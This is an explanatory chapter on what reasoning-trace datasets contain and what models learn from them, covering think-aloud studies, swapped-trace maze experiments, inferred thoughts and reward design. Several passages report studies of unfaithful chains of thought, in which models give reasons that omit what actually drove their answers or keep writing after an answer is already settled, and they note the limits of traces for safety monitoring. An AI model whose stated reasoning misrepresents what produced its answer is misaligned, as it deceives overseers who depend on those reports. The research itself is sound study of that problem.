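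## What do datasets of written reasoning contain, and what do models learn from them?

Most of the reasoning that language models learn from comes from people, who write down only part of what they thought, or from other models, whose written steps may not match the computation behind their answers. It doesn't come with a full log of every move tried, which a search program can record.

### Where the steps come from

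GSM8K is a collection of school maths problems, each with a short worked solution. Suppose a coat costs £24 after a 20% discount and the problem asks for the original price. A solution in the style of GSM8K would be "100% − 20% = 80%, so the original price was 24 ÷ 0.8 = £30." It would leave out a tempting false start, such as adding 20% back on to get £28.80.

Getting people to write out their reasoning also costs considerably more than getting them to label answers, according to *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025). Some projects instead record reasoning as a by-product of the task. The developers of WebGPT, a model that looks things up online, logged what people did in their browsers while researching a question. Many other projects have a strong model write the steps, then discard any reasoning that ends in the wrong answer. Chen, Zhou and colleagues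 warn that reasoning produced this way carries over the biases of the model that wrote it.

Traces from reasoning models do contain false starts. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) follows the word "Wait" through a single trace. Near the beginning, the model writes "Wait" when it identifies its misreading of the problem. More than 1,200 tokens later, it writes "Wait" again and uses another 700 tokens to question a step it had already confirmed. This looks much more like a search than the coat solution does, but it is still generated text, and nobody checked it against what the network was computing.

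People thinking aloud sound different from models simulating them. In a set of chemistry tutoring sessions, one learner's entire remark was "Two atoms". *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that a model simulating the learner at that point wrote that it would lay the problem out step by step, then worked through most of an expert solution. The models' continuations also followed from the preceding text much more closely than the learners' remarks did. So a developer who wants records of beginners getting lost can't just ask a model to write them.

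### What people say while they search

The largest think-aloud experiment so far used a puzzle similar to the one about making 42. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 640 people to say everything they were thinking while they played the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers between 1 and 13. Each person had ten puzzles and three minutes for each. An on-screen message prompted anyone who went quiet. Even so, about a fifth of the recordings contained nothing relevant, and the researchers ended up with 4,947 usable attempts from 541 people.

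A language model converted each transcript into a graph of the search. Each point in the graph is a set of numbers still available, and each link is an operation the person considered. Coding 50 attempts by hand took a researcher more than eight hours on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all of them in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the researchers somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

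People often overlooked division. They solved only 20% of the puzzles that require it, compared with 59% of the rest, and 47% of those who failed a division puzzle never tried dividing. A collection of correct solutions could not show this, because every solution to those puzzles contains a division.

The recordings also show people working backwards, with questions such as "Can I make 12?", but in only 9% of attempts. Those who set one such subgoal solved the puzzle 65% of the time, compared with 53% for those who set none. This difference is less certain, because it shrank or disappeared when other models coded the transcripts. Some remarks, such as "There has to be some multiplication here", didn't fit the graphs because they narrow the search but aren't moves in it.

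ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal, whereas players of the Game of 24 already know the rules. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played. The dataset contains 144 completed games and 136,876 actions, each matched to what the player was saying at the time. It also includes 250 runs by AI agents on the same games.

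Half of the human records describe a rule loosely, without its exact conditions or numbers, compared with 14.3% of the agents' successful records. One player said an enemy was following their path, and planned a detour to lead it away. An agent playing the same game recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row coordinates with a round trip of eight moves. People explored something unfamiliar without a hypothesis in 40.6% of their information-gathering actions, compared with 10.7% for the agents. Another 35.5% of the agents' information-gathering actions mixed several purposes, so the real gap may be smaller. Both groups tested a specific hypothesis in about 49% of these actions.

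Some of the differences between the agents and the people probably reflect what each group wrote down or said. Liu and colleagues counted 593 mistaken beliefs about the rules in 119 agent runs and 15 in 144 human runs. The agents kept notes and wrote code, which recorded their beliefs in a form that someone can check, while a person may hold a wrong idea for several minutes without voicing it. GPT-5.6 Sol also did most of the labelling, although when the researchers checked 100 labels for when a player first understood a rule, they agreed with 97. The dataset includes only completed games, so it contains mistakes that people recovered from but no attempts by people who gave up.

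*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) looked for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a goal, in 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 from people thinking aloud. People and models differed most clearly in their failed attempts. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on their own uncertainty, while models' wrong traces remained highly coherent. Models' traces therefore give a reader, or another model learning from them, less warning of an error. Models also tended to start building a solution before they had worked out what the problem involved.

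### How far a verbal report reveals thought

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people can report their own thinking. In *Protocol Analysis* (1993), the standard defence of such reports, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can say what is in their working memory during a task without much effect on the task, provided nobody asks them to explain themselves. Explaining is extra work, and it can change how people solve the problem.

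The Game of 24 experiment had a control group of 60 people who played without speaking. They solved 53% of their puzzles, while those thinking aloud solved 49% of the same ones. The difference was just short of statistical significance. Talking slowed people down, from an average of 117.7 seconds to 125.1. But the same puzzles were hard for both groups, so Wurgaft and colleagues found no sign that speaking had changed how people reasoned. They also cite an earlier analysis of 94 studies with much the same conclusion.

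People's reports of their thinking can be incomplete even when reporting doesn't change the thinking, and they can also be wrong about causes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often answer such questions with a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, without direct access to the cause.

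These positions can be reconciled, because Ericsson and Simon defended reports of what comes to mind during a task, while Nisbett and Wilson attacked explanations of why something happened. The distinction matters for training data because a worked solution is an explanation written once the answer is known. A think-aloud transcript is better evidence of the order in which ideas occurred to the speaker, but it omits whatever the speaker didn't put into words, perhaps including why 10 × 4 looked promising.

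### Training on traces from the wrong problem

A model could learn a great deal from a trace, or it could benefit from having one without learning the method it describes. To separate these possibilities, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each a 30 × 30 grid. The correct traces came from A\*, a search algorithm that always expands the square with the lowest value of

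$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to square $n$, and $h(n)$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between $n$ and the goal. A square that is 5 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The trace lists each square as the algorithm adds it to the queue or finishes with it.

The researchers then made a second dataset by shuffling the traces. Each maze kept its correct path as the final answer, but the trace before that answer came from a different maze with a different start and goal. They tested the models on several types of maze. "Corridor" mazes have no loops, "scattered" mazes have randomly placed walls, and "cave" mazes have open chambers carved by a random walk.

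| Trained on → tested on | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor → corridor | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridor → cave | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered → scattered | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Scattered → cave | not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Scattered → corridor | not reported | 40.8% | 45.8% |

Models trained on the swapped traces did about as well as those trained on the correct ones on familiar corridor mazes, and far better on scattered ones. They also did better on most unfamiliar types. They learned to write traces for the wrong maze, and none of these was a valid search of the maze in question. Retraining the scattered-maze models from a different random start gave similar results, as did reshuffling the traces.

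Even models trained on correct traces sometimes reached correct answers after invalid ones. On corridor mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct answers followed a valid trace. Reinforcement learning raised the scattered-maze model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces in a smaller dataset, accuracy dropped at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness.

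Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a trace doesn't come from the meaning a person would find in it. They suggest treating the extra tokens as an addition to the prompt, which training shapes to make a correct answer more likely, whether or not it makes sense to anyone. They also advise against relying on traces to monitor models for safety.

The results for these small models are convincing, but their cause is unclear. The extra tokens may have helped by allowing more computation, as meaningless filler did for Opus 4.5 on competition maths. The results may also apply less to large models. These networks had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and were trained only on mazes. A pretrained language model has already learned what "closing a node" or "wait" usually means, so it may be more likely to use the content of the reasoning.

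The researchers' own test of a larger model supports this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 corridor mazes with the traces written in English. Trained on solutions alone, it reached 99.7% on similar mazes, so traces could add little. On mazes with longer corridors, accuracy was 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with solutions alone. On cave mazes, the corresponding figures were 53.4%, 38.1% and 61.5%. The paper describes these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, which seems generous. Swapped traces never clearly beat solutions alone here, and they did worse than correct traces on every unfamiliar type of maze. Only a narrower conclusion carries over to larger models, that higher accuracy after training on traces is weak evidence that a model has learned the procedure in them.

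### Habits copied from the teacher

If large models do learn something from the traces they train on, the choice of teacher model should matter even when every answer is correct. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave about 500,000 maths problems to two strong open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, and kept only the traces that reached the right answer. They then fine-tuned four smaller models on each teacher's traces separately.

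| Student | Average score, DeepSeek-R1 traces | Average score, gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The students had a much lower training loss on DeepSeek's traces (0.2 to 0.3) than on gpt-oss's (about 0.6), yet they learned less from them. The copycat drivers also combined lower prediction error with worse performance. DeepSeek's average loss was lower partly because its traces contain more routine text, such as simple sums. The losses were much closer on words that guide the reasoning, such as "perhaps" or "thus".

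The teachers also reason differently. A third of DeepSeek's steps propose a new idea, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss, and DeepSeek often proposes several in a row without following up on any of them. Its students did the same on new problems and sometimes returned to dead ends they had already explored. Deleting a random tenth of the steps from every trace before training hurt students of gpt-oss much more than students of DeepSeek, some of which improved. This suggests that many of DeepSeek's steps were unnecessary. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the content of a trace is irrelevant.

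Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% when trained on all the DeepSeek traces. Removing the 20% of traces with the largest share of steps containing words like "alternatively" raised the average to 59.4%, while removing the longest 20% instead lowered it to 54.5%. Long traces probably come disproportionately from hard problems, where the extra steps help.

Developers can also remove too much when they tidy traces. *Project Aletheia* (2026) trained small models on 496 traces of logic puzzles that ask whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. One version of the traces kept the points where the solver hit a contradiction and went back. The other had the same final answers, but with these detours edited out. Only models trained on the first version detected and repaired conflicts, and they did so in 5% of cases. The experiment was small and identified backtracking by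 matching phrases, so the result is suggestive at best. But it is consistent with the maze-like task in the previous section, where correct paths contained no examples of turning back.

The position of backtracking in a reasoning trace may help developers decide what to cut. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) marked the backtracking in 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for competition maths problems. Traces with an early, isolated correction often still reached a correct answer, while traces with wrong answers more often had serious backtracking clustered towards the end. This doesn't prove that late backtracking causes the errors, since a model that is already failing to solve a problem will naturally keep backtracking.

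Zeng and colleagues built a training method around a similar distinction. It uses reinforcement learning to discourage tokens the model was relatively unsure of, but only once a trace gets too long. One version shortened Qwen-8B's average response on maths tests from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the shorter traces because all responses were limited to 8,192 tokens. The original model averaged 7,737 on the hardest test, so it probably often ran out of space before it could answer.

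### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

A model's explanations can fail in the same way as the shoppers' did. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the order of multiple-choice options lowered models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the order in their chains of thought and gave other reasons for whichever option they picked. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

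Researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as the reasoning it writes. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the answer each of two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, had reached internally with what it had written so far. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict the final answer from the network's activity partway through the reasoning. They also cut the reasoning off at various points and made the model answer immediately. A separate model read the text up to the same point and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet.

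On general knowledge questions, the classifier could often identify the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. The answer was in effect settled, but the model kept writing as though it were still open. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal answer and its written reasoning developed together. The gap between how fast the classifier and the reader gained accuracy was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so part of its written reasoning on hard questions still came after the answer was in effect settled.

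The text backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost entirely in responses where the model's internal answer also shifted considerably. This is evidence that not every "wait" is just a verbal habit, although the shifts didn't reliably happen at the same point as the words. Being able to read the internal answer early on also doesn't prove that the later text had no influence, because the reasoning could have changed the answer even if it didn't.

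A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models chains of invented facts to follow. For example, a model might be told that Blen's tutor is Grunkum and that Grunkum's rival is Tosk, then asked for the rival of Blen's tutor. It writes "Grunkum" as its first step and then answers "Tosk". The researchers then ran the model again and, at the point where it wrote "Grunkum", replaced its internal activity with activity from a run where the tutor was someone else. If the written step feeds into the answer, the model should now name the other tutor's rival.

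Qwen3-4B did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers made the swap at a random place in the text. Altering the original fact in the question changed the answer in 83% of cases, so the written steps had nearly as much influence as they could have had. The usual test, which edits the word in the text, gave 88.2%, so it seems to exaggerate how faithful the reasoning is. These results come from small models on artificial lookup tasks, where it is hard to see how else the model would keep track of the chain.

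Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct chains of thought from Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one step and made the model continue from there. On ordinary problems from GSM8K, the model reached a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, usually without commenting on the error. Similar changes to numbers in harder arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Like the results for the larger models, this suggests that written reasoning matters most when the model can't reach the answer without it.

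Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the reverse in a weaker model. With Qwen3-1.7B, swapping a step's activity changed the answer as predicted in 68.4% of cases when the chain had two links, but in only 29.7% when it had six. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. So we can't predict from difficulty alone whether a model will use the steps it writes, and a small model may write a long chain it can't follow.

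## Can the missing thoughts be inferred from the finished output?

Most finished work comes with no reasoning trace at all, but the work itself is some evidence of the thinking behind it. In the earlier formula for latent thoughts, $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the output and $z$ is the thought that led to it. Bayes' rule runs that formula backwards, from the output to the thought:

$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

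In the example given with the formula, 20% of solvers noticed that 42 is close to 40. Of those, 90% wrote the sheet that starts with 10 × 4, compared with 22% of all solvers. The chance that someone who wrote that sheet had noticed this is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.22, or 82%, up from 20% before we saw the sheet.

For real text, nobody knows these probabilities, and there are far too many possible thoughts to list. But a language model has been trained on enough text to make a reasonable guess at what the writer was thinking.

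### Writing the thoughts back in

Ruan and colleagues tried this on web pages about mathematics. They cut each page into passages of about eight sentences and gave each passage, together with the three before it, to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The model then wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that would lead from the earlier text to the new passage.

One page covers principal component analysis, which summarises data by finding the directions in which it varies most. The page states that the data must be shifted so that its average is zero, but doesn't explain why. The thought that GPT-4o-mini inserted explains that without the shift, the calculated variances are skewed and the method can pick the wrong directions.

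The researchers then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the passages and thoughts together, randomly placing each thought before or after its passage with equal probability. The model learns to produce a thought and then the text that follows from it when the thought comes first, and to infer a thought from finished text when the thought comes last. Both tasks are ordinary next-token prediction, so one model can learn both.

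They compared this with other ways of training on the same number of tokens, 8 billion. MATH is a set of competition problems, and GSM8K is the set of school problems from the previous section.

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of web text, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens | 11.1% | 12.4% |
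| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Much of the jump from 5.7% to 25.4% comes from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote about 1.1 billion tokens of the training data and is much better at maths than TinyLlama. It wrote a similar amount of text for the paraphrases with reasoning steps, so the 6-point gap between the last two rows is a fairer measure of the gain from presenting the reasoning as thoughts behind a passage. When the researchers separated the thoughts from their passages and mixed them with unrelated text, the scores were 22.4% on MATH and 20.2% on GSM8K, so the pairing matters, especially on GSM8K.

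### Improving without the teacher

Ruan and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve by training on thoughts it had inferred itself. They first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of web text with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, then had it write its own thoughts for another 1.92 billion tokens. Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model with hidden variables by alternating between two steps.

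In the first step, the model reads each passage and proposes four thoughts. Each gets a weight:

$$w = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)}{q(z \mid x, y)}$$

Here $x$ is the earlier text, $y$ is the passage, and $q(z \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the model proposes thought $z$ given both. A thought gets a high weight if it was plausible given the earlier text and makes the passage likely. Dividing by $q$ corrects for thoughts that the model proposes too often. The algorithm then picks one of the four thoughts with probability proportional to its weight.

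Suppose the model is equally likely to propose either of two thoughts. The first has a prior probability of 0.02 and gives the passage a probability of 0.3. The second has a prior probability of 0.03 and gives the passage a probability of 0.05. Their weights are 0.006 and 0.0015, so the algorithm picks the first 80% of the time. (Real probabilities for whole paragraphs are far smaller, but only the ratio matters.) A thought that just quotes the passage has no advantage, because it is as hard to predict as the passage itself.

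In the second step, the researchers retrain the original TinyLlama on the passages with the chosen thoughts. The new model writes the thoughts for the next round.

Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off. The resulting models beat a model trained on the raw text with the same amount of computation, and considering more candidate thoughts per passage improved them further. On GSM8K, scores fell in later rounds when the model was given only a few worked examples, but not when it was fine-tuned on the task.

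In another experiment, the model got new text in each round. The researchers compared training on the latest model's thoughts with training on thoughts from earlier, frozen versions. The latest thoughts worked better, and the gap widened over the rounds, which is good evidence that the thoughts themselves were becoming more useful. It remains unclear whether a model this small could have started without GPT-4o-mini's examples.

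Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, extended the idea to general web text. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write up to 32 thoughts for each document, then inserted them at regular intervals to make one very long document. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on the results and tested how well it predicted ordinary web text without thoughts. It did as well as they would expect from a model trained on 1.80 times as much real text. They report that the earlier study on mathematical text found no such improvement in prediction.

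Rewriting each document 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article had the same effect as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Joining those rewrites to the original in one long document raised that to 1.64 times, even though it involved no inferred reasoning. About half of the inferred thoughts' advantage over separate rewrites might therefore come from keeping related text together.

Here too, the model that wrote the thoughts was much stronger than the one that learned from them. But a student five times the size gained more, which counts against the idea that the student was only catching up with its teacher, since a weaker student would have more catching up to do.

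### Adding reasons to recorded actions

Recordings of people using computers have the same gap, because they show where someone clicked but not why. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings of people doing about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs, with continuous video and a log of every click and keystroke. It describes an earlier collection of human recordings, *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as keeping only occasional screenshots.

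Each step in CUA-Suite also comes with written reasoning that averages 497 words. This can't be a transcript of what people were thinking at the time. The recordings total about 55 hours, so the average task took about 20 seconds, while reading 497 words aloud takes roughly three minutes.

To see what such a reason adds, imagine that someone is totalling a column of sales figures. The recorded step might be:

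- Screen: a spreadsheet with figures in cells B2 to B13
- Action: click 412 pixels across and 655 pixels down

With a reason added, it might become:

- Screen: a spreadsheet with figures in cells B2 to B13
- Thought: the figures end at B13, so the total belongs in the empty cell below, and I need to select that cell before I type the formula
- Action: click 412 pixels across and 655 pixels down

The second version contains the goal and the next step of the plan, neither of which a model could easily infer from a pair of coordinates.

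*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a thought before every action. Its input is the instruction, its earlier thoughts and actions, and the five latest screenshots. It learns largely by practicing on invented tasks, each with a program that checks the result. It completed 56.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, compared with 45.0% for the largest OpenCUA model. The two systems differ in too many ways for this gap to measure the value of the thoughts. The programs check only the final state of the computer, so the agent can earn full reward despite a mistaken thought.

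Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, ran a more direct test with robot demonstrations. A model that can interpret images processed eight recordings at a time and generated, for each one, inner thoughts that would distinguish it from the others. The policy then learned to choose actions based on the current situation and a compressed version of the thought. A second network learned to supply new thoughts while the robot was working.

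On a task where a robot arm lines up a box with a target, plain behavioural cloning succeeded 66% of the time, and a policy that received the thoughts succeeded 80% of the time. A policy that received random numbers instead of the thoughts also beat plain cloning, but by a smaller margin. Part of the benefit therefore did not depend on what the thoughts contained, as with the small maze models that learned well from traces of the wrong maze.

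### Many thoughts fit one action

The person with the spreadsheet may have clicked below the last figure to enter a total. They may also have clicked there to check that the cell was really empty. Suppose the first thought has a prior probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, and each leads to that click half the time. Seeing the click gives the first thought a probability of

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.7$$

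If two reasons are equally likely to produce a click, seeing the click doesn't change the probability of either reason. A million more recordings of the same click would leave those probabilities unchanged for each one. If the likelier reason has a probability of 70%, a model that always supplies it will be wrong for 30% of the clicks, and a learner trained on the model's reasons will never see the other one.

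The main objection to inferring thoughts from outputs is that a model can give a sensible reason for someone else's click without any access to the real reason. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings were in much the same position. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) calls this rationalisation, and reserves "reasoning" for the process that actually led to the action.

One example is a café customer who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order, but thirst would more naturally lead to water. "I like orange juice" explains the particular choice. Because the two thoughts make different orders likely, the order helps to tell them apart. If thirst leads to orange juice 10% of the time and a liking for it does so 80% of the time, the order lowers the probability of thirst from 0.7 to 0.23 and raises that of the liking from 0.3 to 0.77.

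### Testing a reason by what it predicts

Recon tests inferred reasons by how well they predict a person's action. Given the situation and the action, a model generates four possible reasons that don't reveal the action. The model then predicts the action from only the situation and one of the reasons. A second model rates how close each prediction is to what the person did, and Recon keeps the reason that led to the closest one.

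Zhu and colleagues applied this to what eight people said or wrote: two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. They gave a model eight of a person's past replies, each with a reason attached, and had it predict a new reply. They then compared its prediction with one based on the same replies and ordinary rationalisations.

Predictions that used Recon's reasons were closer to the real reply in 54.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, but the judge had also helped select those reasons. When a model from a different company did the final judging, the figure fell to 52.1%, and only the Supreme Court results were clearly above 50%. Two human raters preferred Recon's predictions 60.7% of the time, but they saw only 100 pairs, from a different model. The improvement is probably real but small.

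Recon's reasons seemed to contain some information about the individual. On the Supreme Court data, Recon won 61.3% of comparisons when the past replies and reasons came from the right justice, and 49.0% when they came from someone else.

The researchers also trained a model to write both its reasoning and the reply from the situation alone, rewarding it only for matching the real reply. When they attached its reasoning to the past replies, the resulting predictions won 38.4% of comparisons against ordinary rationalisations. So reasoning that accompanies well-matched replies doesn't necessarily help another model. Training a model to write reasons that allow reconstruction worked better, although unevenly. On the prime ministers' replies, the win rate was 70.0% when the model writing the reasons had 4 billion parameters and 50.0% when it had 8 billion.

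Recon estimates $p(y \mid x, z)$ but doesn't score the prior, $p(z \mid x)$. "I promised my doctor I would drink a glass of orange juice today" would reconstruct the café order almost perfectly, however rare such promises are. The expectation-maximisation method includes the prior in its weights, so it would give a far-fetched reason less weight. Recon relies on the model not to propose one. Neither method can distinguish between two reasons that are equally plausible and predict the action equally well.

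### Finding another route to the expert's answer

A model that only needs to solve problems can search for its own reasoning instead of reproducing the expert's, provided something can grade its answers. A program can grade the answer to a number puzzle, but not a poem.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) replace the checking program with a learned critic. They note that fitting the expert's answers exactly would mean adding up the probability of every line of reasoning that could lead to each answer, which is impractical. They instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour.

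One language model plays two roles. As the policy, it takes a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. As the critic, it takes the question with one answer from the expert and one from the policy, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for picking correctly, and the policy gets one when the critic picks the policy's answer. Both get a partial reward for a tie. In one setting, the critic's reward was 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it did best to choose only when its choice had more than a 55% chance of being correct.

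Comparing both answers side by side gives the critic a standard to judge against. If it judges one answer at a time, its task gets harder as the policy improves, until its verdicts are no better than chance and give the policy nothing to learn from. The critic never receives the policy's reasoning, so the policy can use any reasoning that leads to a good answer.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on the puzzle of making 24 from four numbers, on a broad set of maths problems called DeepMath, and on writing poems. For the poems, they measured how often GPT-5 rated the model's poem above the expert's. The puzzle model had 1.5 billion parameters and the others had 7 billion.

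| Training method | Making 24 | DeepMath | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with rationalisations | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Rewarding reasoning that makes the expert's answer likelier | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| Learned critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checking program | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

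Adding rationalisations made results much worse on the number puzzle. The untrained model wrote them, and a model that can solve only 2% of the puzzles is unlikely to explain the solutions well. On DeepMath, where the untrained model solved 44.2% of the problems, its rationalisations helped.

The critic came close to the checking program on the puzzle, where verifying an answer takes only a little arithmetic. The gap was larger on DeepMath, where verifying an answer can mean solving the whole problem. A difference in model size doesn't explain this, because with 1.5 billion parameters the critic was still 9.6 points behind on DeepMath, compared with 3.3 on the puzzle.

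The policy trained with the critic also learned to propose combinations, check them and go back when they failed, which the fine-tuned model did not do. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% when it could write up to 4,096 tokens, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. The expert answers contained no failed attempts, so the model must have developed this search during its own attempts, perhaps from behaviors learned in pretraining.

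When the expert's reasoning is available, a critic can learn from it too. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to score the tokens of a reasoning trace. A critic trained only to tell expert traces from the model's might learn to recognise the expert's writing style, so they count a trace from the model as good if it reaches the expert's answer, and create bad traces by putting errors into some of the expert's.

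If $D$ is the critic's probability that a token belongs to good reasoning, the reward for it is

$$r = \log D - \log(1 - D)$$

The reward is 0 when the critic is undecided and about 2.2 when $D$ is 0.9. The researchers tried giving it at every token, at every fifteenth token, or only at the end. When they used the best of these three options for each combination of model and dataset, the method beat fine-tuning on the expert's traces in seven of nine combinations. For one model on GSM8K, accuracy was 85.8% with a reward at the end, 70.1% with fine-tuning, and 38.4% with a reward at every token. Rewarding every token did worst because the critic's mistakes then affected the training signal throughout the trace.

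Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external checker. This is true but makes the method sound a little better than it is, because on school maths, comparing a final answer with the expert's is nearly the same as checking it. The method would be harder to apply to poems, since two good poems need not match.

### A useful thought and the author's own

The web page on principal component analysis explains the method informally, using distances and sums of squares. Before one passage, GPT-4o-mini inserted a thought about eigenvectors and the Rayleigh quotient, an expression from linear algebra that the author may never have had in mind. The mathematics is relevant, and TinyLlama may well learn more from it than from the author's actual thoughts. The thought also leads directly to the passage, because GPT-4o-mini had already read it. The author may have spent ten minutes on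 a wrong idea first, and the finished page contains almost no clue to what that idea was.

The author's own thoughts matter more when the aim is to predict what a particular person will do. Zhu and colleagues say that a reason selected by Recon need not be the person's true reasoning. They also ran a small test with GPT-5-mini as the "person", so that they had the original reasoning. Another model predicted GPT-5-mini's replies, using past replies as examples. Predictions based on GPT-5-mini's own reasoning beat those based on inferred reasons in 56.4% of 307 comparisons. This suggests that the original reasoning contains something the inferred reasons miss, although GPT-5-mini is also the stronger model and may simply write more helpful reasoning.

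People who make the same choice for different reasons can act differently when circumstances change. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the café customer likes orange juice and a 30% chance that they wanted vitamin C for a cold. Someone who likes orange juice has a 90% chance of ordering it again next month, while someone who had a cold has a 10% chance. The right forecast is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, but a model that assumes the customer likes orange juice will predict 90%. If the customer comes back and orders coffee, the chance that they like orange juice drops from 70% to about 21%. It takes a second visit to distinguish the two reasons, but a dataset of finished outputs often records only one visit.

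## Should training reward the steps or the result?

Copying reasoning ties a model to someone else's steps, whether a search program recorded them, a person wrote them down or another model guessed them. A developer can instead let the model write its own steps and grade its work. The model is then free to find a better approach, but the developer has to choose whether to grade the steps or the result.

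Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision scores the individual steps. Suppose a model is asked for the original price of the coat that costs £24 after a 20% discount, and it writes "20% of £24 is £6, and £24 + £6 = £30." The answer is correct, so outcome supervision gives it full marks. But the model took 20% of the wrong price and miscalculated it (20% of £24 is £4.80), and the two mistakes happened to cancel out. Process supervision would mark the first step as wrong.

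A wrong result also gives little information about where an attempt failed. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, and the answer is right only if every step is. All ten are right in $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of attempts. In the other 40%, a given step is wrong only 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 12.5% of the time, so training that penalises the whole failed attempt penalises almost nine good steps on average. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The misplaced penalties average out over many attempts, because good steps appear more often in successes, but the learner rarely succeeds at long solutions.

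### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They reported two error rates: the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and the share of right answers that had at least one wrong step behind them, according to human raters.

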